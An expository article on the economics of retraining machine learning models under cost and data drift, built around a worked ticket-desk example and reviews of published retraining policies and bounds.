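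More labels also narrow the middle zone. If the desk labels 2,000 tickets and observes a share of 0.30, Hoeffding's 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.33. The guaranteed gain rises from £10,000 to about £29,000, and the largest possible gain falls from £90,000 to about £53,000. A retraining cost of £40,000 still falls between them. If the true share is exactly 0.30, retraining breaks even, so neither choice loses money and no number of labels would show one to be better. Even at the ends of the interval, the wrong choice would lose no more than about £13,000.

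These intervals assume that the desk fixes the sample size in advance. If it checks after every ticket and stops as soon as the result favours retraining, it is more likely to be misled by chance. Balachandran uses intervals that remain valid whenever the team decides to stop.

Waiting for labels has its own cost, because the old model keeps making predictions in the meantime. Digalakis and colleagues assume that the new model improves with more data, quickly at first and then more slowly. Waiting makes it better but leaves fewer predictions to benefit. Suppose the ticket desk could label every ticket for free as it arrived, and the true share was 0.30. After n tickets, the average total gain from switching would be

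£1 × (1,000,000 − n) × (0.04 − 0.21/n)

where 0.21/n is the error from estimating the share. The best time to switch is after about 2,300 tickets, and waiting for 20,000 would lose several hundred pounds.

Nobody knows the learning curve in advance. Digalakis and colleagues tested several rules on 705,302 loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending platform. The old model used 7 pieces of information per loan, and the new one used 29. One rule switched to the new model if the lower confidence limit on the net gain was positive and stopped collecting data if the upper limit was negative. Its early estimates were so noisy that it sometimes rejected a model that would have produced a net gain later. A rule that also projected recent improvement forward did nearly as well as the best possible timing in both main scenarios. The researchers chose the costs in these scenarios themselves, so the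 study is better evidence about timing than about whether lenders should switch.

### Recalibrating, refitting or leaving the model alone

So far the desk has chosen between keeping its prediction of 0.10 and paying for a full retraining. Suppose it could also change the prediction to 0.30 for free. If all shares from 0.20 to 0.40 are equally likely, this change would gain £40,000 on average and never lose money. Learning the true share through a full retraining would then add about £3,300 on average, and at most £10,000, so the most the desk should pay for it would fall from £43,300 to £3,300. A team that compares an expensive retraining only with the current model can easily overlook a cheap correction that gives most of the benefit.

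Hoffman and colleagues compare three options for researchers who use a model's predictions to estimate some other quantity: keep the model, recalibrate the results with a few labelled cases, or refit the model on new data. The method takes each option's expected squared error and adds a penalty for random variation in that error. For recalibration, it adds another penalty for uncertainty about how far the data have drifted. The researchers choose the sizes of the penalties so that, just after training, the method would recommend a change less than 5% of the time.

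The main example is a hypothetical data centre in New South Wales that uses forecasts to estimate how electricity demand responds to price. When the state's grid joined neighbouring Victoria's in 1997, the error in the estimates rose from 0.186 to 0.903. Refitting would cost $4,000 of the $4,800 budget, leaving enough for only eight new price measurements. The method recommended recalibrating before the grids joined and refitting afterwards. In a check on the following month, the mean squared error was 1.37 with the old model, 0.73 after recalibration and 0.08 after refitting.

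The money saved is less clear. Hoffman and colleagues report total billing errors of about $411,000 for the refitted model and $837,000 for the recalibrated one. But the models' estimated monthly bills don't match these totals. The refitted model's estimate was about $635,000 above the actual bill, while the recalibrated model's was only about $454,000 below it.

They also applied the method to Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from internet searches. Google launched it in 2008 and hardly updated the model afterwards. With the data available in 2008, the method recommended against refitting for nearly all choices of the penalties. By 2011, before the large overestimates of the 2012–13 season, it recommended refitting for nearly all of them. This suggests that the model was due for an update. However, the costs were invented, and the method assumes that a refitted model would be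 as accurate as the original was. The exercise also doesn't show whether refitting would have prevented the overestimates.

The method also takes the budget as given. It shows how to get the best estimate for $4,800, but not whether the estimate is worth that much. A team that could keep the money or spend it elsewhere still has to check the break-even condition.

### Getting more from a data budget

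If labels make up most of the retraining cost, buying them more efficiently can move a decision from the middle zone into the one where retraining is always worth the cost. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between sources that differ in price and in their mix of people.

In one example, researchers have $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index of adults in a state where 25% are physically active. A measurement costs $1 at an urban clinic, where 80% of people are active, and $2 at a rural clinic, where 25% are active, as in the state as a whole. The researchers learn whether someone is active only after paying for the measurement.

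The best plan maximizes the effective sample size:

total number of cases / Σ [q(z)²/p(z)]

where q(z) is group z's share of the target population and p(z) is its share of the combined sample. The sum is 1 if the sample matches the population and larger otherwise.

| Plan | Urban cases | Rural cases | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban only | 1,000 | 0 | 346 |
| Rural only | 0 | 500 | 500 |
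| Best plan | 152 | 424 | 529 |

The best plan buys some cheap, unrepresentative cases. The researchers correct for the imbalance by averaging the results within each group and weighting each average by the group's share of the state's population. Harding and colleagues prove that, for large budgets, no other combination of sampling plan and estimator has a meaningfully lower worst-case squared error. The effective sample sizes in the table come from their formula. Based on those sizes, the saving here is modest, since matching the best plan with rural cases alone would cost about $1,059.

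For prediction models, Harding and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the excess loss that depend on the effective sample size in the same way. The bounds still differ by a factor that grows with the number of groups and the rarity of the smallest one, so the plan may not be optimal for prediction. Harding and colleagues also assume that the groups' shares are known and that people in the same group have the same distribution of outcomes at every source. If active people at the urban clinic differed from active people elsewhere, the cheap cases would bias the estimate, and buying more of them wouldn't help.

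### Uncertain costs, new failures and harm to groups

Nobody knows the costs in the break-even condition precisely, but the zones can allow for this. The desk can safely retrain if the highest plausible cost is below the guaranteed gain, and can safely keep its model if the lowest plausible cost is above the largest possible gain. But the middle zone can become very wide. If a unit of loss might be worth anything from 50p to £2, the possible gain runs from £5,000 to £180,000.

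Katz suggests halving and doubling each cost to see whether the decision changes. If the estimated retraining cost is £40,000 and all shares are equally likely, the desk would retrain at £20,000 and £40,000 but not at £80,000. Getting a firm quote might then be more useful than labelling more tickets. Katz accepts that some organizations can't estimate the cost of a bad prediction. In that case, the method can only show which assumptions would justify each choice.

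A new model can also fail in ways the old one didn't, for example because of a software fault or a mislabelled batch of data. If there is a 2% chance of a failure that costs £300,000, the desk should subtract £6,000 from the expected gain. Under the guaranteed-gain rule, the possibility of such a failure makes the guarantee negative, so the desk would never retrain. The same reasoning would rule out almost any change to any system, so it is more useful to limit the damage, for example by using the new model on 10,000 tickets first and keeping the old one ready.

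Balachandran's method lets a team check a new model before relying on it by running it alongside the old one. In tests with deliberately harmful updates, it flagged them after a median of 964 cases and gave no false alarms. The main guarantee assumes that cases are independent and that their distribution doesn't change during the check. The method can't detect a failure that appears only under later conditions.

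Average loss can also hide harm to particular groups. Suppose 90% of the desk's tickets are about product A and the rest are about product B. A specialist is needed for 30% of product A tickets and 10% of product B tickets, so the overall share is 0.28. Changing the prediction from 0.10 to 0.28 gains £32,400 over a million tickets, but that total combines a gain of about £35,600 on product A with a loss of about £3,200 on product B. Retraining at a cost of £20,000 therefore passes the break-even test even though it makes predictions worse for product B's customers.

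The desk can require a non-negative guaranteed gain for each group as well as a large enough total gain. Balachandran's method can check a new model separately for each group, although a small group may take a long time to provide enough cases. In this example, the desk could predict 0.30 for product A and leave product B at 0.10. This would harm neither group and raise the total gain to £36,000.

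## Deciding again and again as data change

A team that expects to retrain more than once can't simply repeat the one-off break-even test every month, because the benefit of retraining now lasts until the next retraining. Waiting lets errors build up, but it also gives the next model more and newer data.

Suppose the ticket desk handles 100,000 tickets a month and loses £1 for each unit of Brier loss. Each retraining costs £5,000 and sets the desk's prediction exactly to the true share. If the share rises by 0.01 a month, a prediction m months old has an excess loss of (0.01m)² per ticket, or £10 × m² a month.

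| Months between retrainings | Retraining cost per month | Excess loss per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £1,667 | £17 | £1,683 |
| 6 | £833 | £92 | £925 |
| 9 | £556 | £227 | £782 |
| 12 | £417 | £422 | £838 |
| 23 | £217 | £1,650 | £1,867 |

The desk keeps its average monthly cost lowest, at £782, by retraining once the coming month's excess loss exceeds that amount, which happens when the prediction is nine months old. Waiting until a single month's excess loss exceeds the £5,000 cost of retraining would take 23 months and cost more than twice as much per month.

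This calculation assumes steady, known drift. Most of the research is about what to do when nobody knows how fast the data will change.

### Return on investment and staleness cost

Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, treat each update as an investment. They divide the loss an update saves by its cost, and recommend updating only if the expected return is high enough. They measure the saving by running the old model alongside the new one until the next update and comparing the two on the same cases. The cost includes expenses a team has even when it doesn't update, such as drift detectors and memory for stored data.

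One of their examples is a chemical plant whose sensors may report every second, although changes that require a new model, such as a new supplier, happen about once a year. An algorithm that updated on every reading would make 30 million updates a year. The measured return from one update is also a poor guide to the return from the next. At the ticket desk, retraining after nine months removes an excess loss of £810 a month, but retraining again a month later removes only £10 a month.

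*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* turns the trade-off into decision rules. Its algorithm, CARA, estimates the current model's staleness cost from the model's errors on recent labelled cases, giving more weight to cases similar to those the model must now predict. It then subtracts the same estimate for the model's training data. One version retrains when the staleness cost in a single period passes a threshold, another when the total since the last retraining does, and a third at fixed intervals. CARA chooses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest cost on past data.

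The experiments also included an untuned rule that retrained only when one period's staleness cost exceeded the retraining cost, much like the desk that waits 23 months. On a synthetic dataset with gradual drift, this rule's total cost averaged 185% above the lowest possible, compared with 46% for CARA's tuned threshold. On three real datasets, the tuned threshold's cost was 6% to 26% above the lowest possible, compared with 57% to 286% for two standard drift detectors.

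These totals use CARA's own estimate of staleness, which may differ from the actual number of errors. On the forest-cover dataset, the drift detector ADWIN was 80% accurate, compared with 66% for the tuned threshold, but it retrained 43 times to the threshold's 17. Regol and colleagues also object that CARA assumes the task stays equally difficult. If outcomes simply become harder to predict, the staleness cost rises even though no new model would do better.

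### Forecasting the errors of future models

Regol and colleagues put both kinds of cost on one scale. Over T periods, the total to minimize is

α × number of retrainings + sum over periods of the error of the model in use

where α is the retraining cost divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. With α = 0.9, one retraining costs as much as errors on 90% of a period's predictions. At the ticket desk, with Brier loss in place of errors, α is 0.05.

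Minimizing this total requires estimates of the errors that future models will make on future data. The method forecasts these errors with a linear regression fitted to past ones. The predictors are the training period, the test period, the gap between the two and how far the average inputs have recently moved. In the experiments, the method started with only 21 observed errors and then made eight decisions, adding new observations as they came in.

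Each forecast is a probability distribution, so the method can simulate the total remaining cost with and without retraining now. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining. This comparison is between two bad cases, which may come from different futures, and it doesn't put a lower bound on the gain from retraining. Suppose the cost of keeping the model has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the cost of retraining has a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If both are normally distributed, the 95th percentiles are 2.66 and 2.36, so the method retrains even though retraining costs 0.2 more on average.

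Such cases are probably rare in the method as built. It gives every forecast the same variance and treats the forecasts as independent, so the two totals have a similar spread and the rule's decision depends mostly on their averages. In a separate test on six datasets, the 95th percentile did better than the 50th on five and slightly worse on the sixth, electricity prices. The largest difference was about 4%.

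The main experiments compared the method with three versions of CARA and several drift detectors on seven datasets. The table gives the total cost summed over a range of α, from zero to the point where an ideal schedule, chosen with full knowledge of future errors, includes no retraining.

| Dataset | Forecasting method | Best competitor | Ideal schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.578 | 2.715 | 2.422 |
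| Gauss (synthetic) | 0.383 | 0.384 | 0.372 |
| Circles (synthetic) | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 | 2.230 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.1293 | 0.1294 | 0.1275 |
| Game reviews | 0.319 | 0.320 | 0.317 |
| Wildlife photographs | 3.050 | 3.737 | 2.497 |

The forecasting method was best on every dataset except flight delays, where CARA was best. On the electricity price, circles and wildlife photograph datasets, it closed about half of the gap between the best competitor and the ideal schedule. On Yelp reviews, the improvement was too small to matter in practice. The wildlife result comes from only three trials.

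The electricity figures show how the methods respond to a change in the retraining cost.

| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Total cost | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| CARA, periodic | 1.0 | 69% | 2.54 | 1.0 | 69% | 3.34 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |
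| Ideal schedule | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |

ADWIN ignores retraining cost, so it retrains as often when that cost is nine times as high. The forecasting method adjusts, but when the cost is low it retrains less than half as often as it should. Small differences in the table may not be meaningful. At α = 0.9, neither CARA's threshold version nor the ideal schedule ever retrained, yet their costs are 2.78 and 2.68, so the rows probably cover different trials.

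The method needs a value for α, which a team may know only roughly. On the game reviews, Regol and colleagues found that the total cost rose by more than 1% only when α was far off.

### A limit on the number of retrainings

Regol and colleagues also derive a limit that a team could check before building any forecasting system. Let L be the most that a model's error in any period can change if its training data are one period newer. They state that the best schedule contains at most

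T − √(α/L)

retrainings. With T = 8, α = 0.9 and L = 0.02, the limit is 1.29, which permits one retraining.

But that retraining could never save as much as it costs. Retraining in period t makes the model t periods newer for the remaining T + 1 − t periods, so it saves at most Lt(T + 1 − t). This is at most L(T + 1)²/4, or about 0.41 here, which is less than half the cost. Each further retraining can't save more than this either, because it replaces a newer model. The best schedule is therefore not to retrain at all, and the same is true whenever α is above L(T + 1)²/4.

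The published limit can also be too low. Suppose α is 0.01 and a model's error rises by 0.02 with each period it ages. It is then best to retrain in all eight periods, because each retraining saves at least twice its cost, but the formula gives a limit of seven.

### How few retrainings stable data need

When the data don't change, retraining only helps by adding more examples, and each extra example usually helps less than the one before. Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates*, prove that a team can then skip nearly all retrainings. Let a_t be the expected loss of a model trained on t cases, and suppose it never rises as t grows. Retraining after every case gives a total expected loss over T cases of

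a_0 + a_1 + … + a_(T−1)

Retraining only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on cases at most doubles this total.

The model trained on 2^k cases, for k of at least 1, handles a stretch of at most the next 2^k cases, with a total loss of at most 2^k × a_(2^k). A model retrained after every case would have had a loss of at least a_(2^k) on each of the previous 2^(k−1) cases, because it had less training data then. The doubling schedule's loss in each stretch is therefore at most twice the other model's loss in the stretch before. The doubling schedule's loss on the first two cases is a_0 + a_1, which is at most 2a_0. Adding up all the stretches gives the result.

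For a million cases, this schedule needs only 20 retrainings. (The published count is one too low for some values of T. For seven cases it lists retrainings after the first and second, but the proof also needs one after the fourth.)

Even 20 retrainings would be far too many for the ticket desk if its share stayed at 0.30. After the desk estimates the share from 1,000 tickets, the remaining excess loss averages 0.21/1,000 per ticket, or £210 over a million tickets, so a second retraining could not recover its £5,000 cost.

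If the loss falls more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/√t, even fewer retrainings are enough, because most of the total loss comes from later cases. Sima and colleagues show that the number of retrainings then needs to grow only as fast as log log T. For a million cases, their formula gives four retrainings, after about 1,250, 44,000, 263,000 and 640,000 cases. If the loss is exactly 1/√t, the total loss on this schedule is about 2.3 times the total with retraining after every case.

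They tested this schedule on up to 10,000 handwritten digits. It produced three to four times as many errors as a network that took a small training step after every digit. The theory ignores constant factors of this size, but they might matter to a business.

### What changes when the data drift

If the distribution changes abruptly a few times, Sima and colleagues restart the schedule after each change. Their algorithm adds up the current model's losses since its last update and compares the total with the learning curve's prediction. If the excess is too large to be due to chance, the algorithm discards the older data and starts again. With high probability, its total loss is within logarithmic factors of their bound for a team that knows when the changes happen. The algorithm must be given the number of changes to expect, and the proof assumes that some available classifier is perfect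 between changes.

Suppose the distribution drifts gradually, moving by at most γ in total variation distance with each new case. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm then makes at most about Tγ^(1/3) errors over T cases, with about the same number of retrainings. If γ is one in a million, this is roughly one error and one retraining per hundred cases. γ is unknown in the theorem's statement, but the proof uses it to set the algorithm's expected number of changes.

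Sima and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on past losses can be nearly optimal on every learning problem. Their proof uses two problems and allows two retrainings. If a rule is chosen without knowing which problem applies, its total loss on at least one of them exceeds the best possible by a factor that grows as a power of T. The doubling schedule avoids this because its number of retrainings can grow with T. A team that can retrain only a few times therefore needs some idea of how fast its model learns.

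### Switching to a challenger, or giving up on it

A team may have a promising alternative model that isn't good enough yet. Digalakis and colleagues study a challenger model that uses newly available information, so it starts with very little training data. At each evaluation, the firm can switch to the challenger, discard it for good or keep collecting data.

Suppose the challenger's gain per case after training on n cases is g − hn^(−β), where g is its eventual gain, h measures how far behind it starts and β measures how fast it learns. With T cases in total, the best time to switch maximizes (T − n)(g − hn^(−β)). For large T, this is approximately

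n = (βhT/g)^(1/(1+β))

With g = 0.04, h = 0.21, β = 1 and a million tickets, the best time is about 2,300 tickets, which matches the earlier calculation for the ticket desk. If the challenger learns more slowly, with β = 1/2, the best time grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

In this model, the cost of data per case is the same before and after the switch, and the switching cost is fixed. Costs therefore affect whether to switch but not when. Discarding is right if the gain from even the best-timed switch would be less than these costs.

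The firm usually doesn't know the learning curve. Digalakis and colleagues prove that it can still do well by stopping after roughly T^(2/3) cases and making a reliable decision. Its expected shortfall relative to perfect timing is of order T^(2/3)√(log T), so the shortfall per case vanishes as T grows. For a million cases, the total is about 37,000, ignoring constant factors. The ticket desk could gain at most £40,000 at a share of 0.30, so the theorem guarantees almost none of that gain. Their algorithms evaluate the challenger at widening intervals. If training cost is proportional to the amount of data and each evaluation uses twice as much data as the last, all the training runs together cost less than twice as much as the final one.

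The theory also assumes that the current model's performance stays fixed. After a sudden drift, the team has to decide how much new data to collect before retraining. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai propose a test for this, called CALIPER, in *When to Retrain after Drift*. It predicts each new observation from similar earlier ones since the drift and gradually narrows what counts as similar. If there are enough effective data points and the error doesn't rise with this narrowing, the test treats the data as sufficient for retraining.

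On datasets from four fields, retraining when CALIPER gave the signal did at least as well as retraining with the best fixed amount of data. The test relies on each observation depending on the current state of some system, as sensor readings often do. Tickets from unrelated customers may not have this property.

### Fixed schedules against drift triggers

Retraining on a fixed schedule can work better than retraining when an alarm detects drift. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) used 3,933 simulated runs to compare retraining at fixed intervals, retraining when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and retraining when ADWIN detected a change. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and the old model stayed in use until its replacement was ready. The data were one synthetic stream and two real ones, on network intrusions and loan defaults.

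The table shows accuracy after the drift began in the synthetic stream, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Fixed intervals were clearly better under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, where the data switched between two patterns every 1,000 cases, both triggers did slightly better, though the error threshold's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the network data, fixed intervals reached 88.4% under abrupt drift, compared with 78.0% for the error threshold and 61.8% for ADWIN, but these figures come from only three versions of the stream.

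The error threshold often used its retrainings on random fluctuations before the drift. When replacement models were ready quickly, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none afterwards. Slower deployment raised its accuracy under abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because it couldn't start a new retraining while another was in progress and so still had some left when the drift came. ADWIN retrained too rarely under gradual drift, which seldom produced a contrast sharp enough to trigger retraining.

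Delays can disrupt a fixed schedule too. If retraining is scheduled every 500 cases but a replacement model takes 520 cases to arrive, the system skips every other retraining and carries out only about 10 of the 20 budgeted.

The differences between policies almost disappeared when the model also received a small update after every labelled case. On the synthetic stream, accuracy was between 77.1% and 77.4% under all three policies and under the policy of never retraining. None of 54 comparisons across the datasets showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. By the time any policy triggered a full retraining, the small updates had already adapted the model.

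"Never retraining" in those runs therefore meant updating continuously. The simulation assigned no cost to these updates. Each update also needed a correct label immediately after the prediction, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Dasari used only linear models, and a large network might respond differently to small updates.

The study measured accuracy under a cap on retrainings and did not reward policies for using fewer, which favours a schedule that uses every retraining allowed. In the electricity experiment by Regol and colleagues, where each retraining added to the cost, CARA's periodic version had the highest cost of the methods shown above when α was 0.9. A fixed schedule is a sensible default for a team that has already paid for its retrainings, but it isn't necessarily the cheapest policy for a team that pays for each one.

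### Learning when to retrain by trial and error

A system can also learn a retraining policy from the results of its own decisions. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different actions and learns which work best in which circumstances. After each batch of 200 flights, the bandit either updates a model that predicts delays or leaves it unchanged. The bandit's reward is the model's improvement in performance minus penalties for computing time and for each update.

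The bandit updated the model about nine times per run and spent 0.27 seconds on updates, compared with 2.29 seconds for a schedule that updated every tenth batch. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted delays that were real with the share of real delays that were predicted, was 0.207, compared with 0.172 for the schedule. The choice of reward greatly affected the results. In a separate test, a bandit rewarded for accuracy made 169 updates, while one rewarded for F1 made eight and had a higher F1 score.

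These results are weak evidence that the policy is useful. About 17.5% of flights were late, so a model that predicted a delay for every flight would get an F1 score of about 0.30, higher than any policy scored in the study. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for random guessing, was between 50% and 51% for both the bandit and the schedule. The study also reports zero on every measure for the policy of never updating, so readers can't tell whether any of the updates helped.

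### Worst-case bounds as triggers

A team could instead recalculate a worst-case bound each month and retrain when it passes some limit. Minimax risk classifiers, which allow a margin λ_i around each feature's estimated average, show how such a bound behaves under drift. If the average can move by d_i a month, the margin must grow to λ_i + kd_i after k months without new labels. For a fixed classifier with weights μ, the upper bound on error then rises by

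k Σ d_i|μ_i|

The classifier that always outputs "no" at the ticket desk has a weight of −1 on the share of specialist tickets. If that share can change by 0.01 a month, the classifier's worst-case error rate rises from 40% to 46% after six months.

The bound rises by this much even if the share hasn't changed, and retraining on the same labels wouldn't lower it. An alarm based on the bound is therefore a good reason to label some new tickets, but not to retrain.

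A trigger based on the gain is more useful. In the steady-drift example, retraining is worthwhile once the excess loss reaches about 0.0078 per ticket, which happens in the ninth month. Suppose the desk labels some tickets each month and calculates Hoeffding's 95% interval for the share. It could retrain when the guaranteed gain reaches 0.0078, or when the largest possible excess loss does. If each sample share happens to equal the true share, the triggers go off in these months:

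| Labels per month | Margin | Guaranteed gain reaches 0.0078 | Largest possible excess loss reaches 0.0078 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.096 | Month 19 | Immediately |
| 2,000 | 0.030 | Month 12 | Month 6 |
| 20,000 | 0.010 | Month 10 | Month 8 |

With 200 labels, one trigger takes twice as long as it should to fire, and the other fires every month. More labels bring both closer to month 9, but at £2 each, 2,000 labels would cost £4,000 a month, far more than the £782 the desk pays if it retrains every nine months. Monitoring is worth more when changes are irregular or large, because a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to them.

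Repeated checks also weaken the guarantee. Each monthly interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true share, so at least one miss over two years is fairly likely. To keep the chance of any miss below 5% across 24 checks, the desk would have to widen the margin for 200 labels from 0.096 to 0.131, which would further delay the guaranteed-gain trigger.

### When predictions change the data

All these methods assume that the model doesn't affect the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the ticket desk uses its prediction q to decide how many specialists to schedule, and staff pass on more tickets when more specialists are free. Let the resulting share be

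θ = 0.10 + 0.5q

Predicting 0.10 produces a share of 0.15. The desk sees that its prediction is too low and changes it to 0.15, which raises the share to 0.175. If it keeps retraining, both numbers approach 0.20. Every retraining increases the expected Brier loss, which is 0.10 + 0.3q at prediction q, even though each step looks like an improvement on the latest data. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.145 after the first retraining and eventually approaches 0.16.

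Running the old model alongside the new one, as Žliobaitė and colleagues recommend, wouldn't reveal the problem, because both would be scored on data that the new one produced. At a share of 0.175, the old prediction of 0.10 has a loss of 0.15 and the new one has a loss of 0.145, so the new model would look better by 0.005. The desk would have to go back to scheduling with the old prediction for a while to see the share and the loss fall again.

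Feedback in the other direction can make retraining endless. Suppose a high prediction leads the desk to train its ordinary staff, and the share becomes 0.40 − q. Predicting 0.10 then produces a share of 0.30, and predicting 0.30 produces a share of 0.10. A desk that always retrains to the latest share alternates between these two predictions and is wrong by 0.20 every time, although a constant prediction of 0.20 would be correct.

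Changing a prediction can still guarantee a lower expected loss when the change slightly affects the outcome. If the share stays between 0.20 and 0.40 and the change doesn't affect it, moving the prediction from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers the expected loss by at least 0.01. The new prediction's expected loss rises by 0.60 for each unit increase in the share, so the change still helps if it raises the share by less than about 0.017. Past data can't show that the effect is this small if the desk has never changed its prediction.
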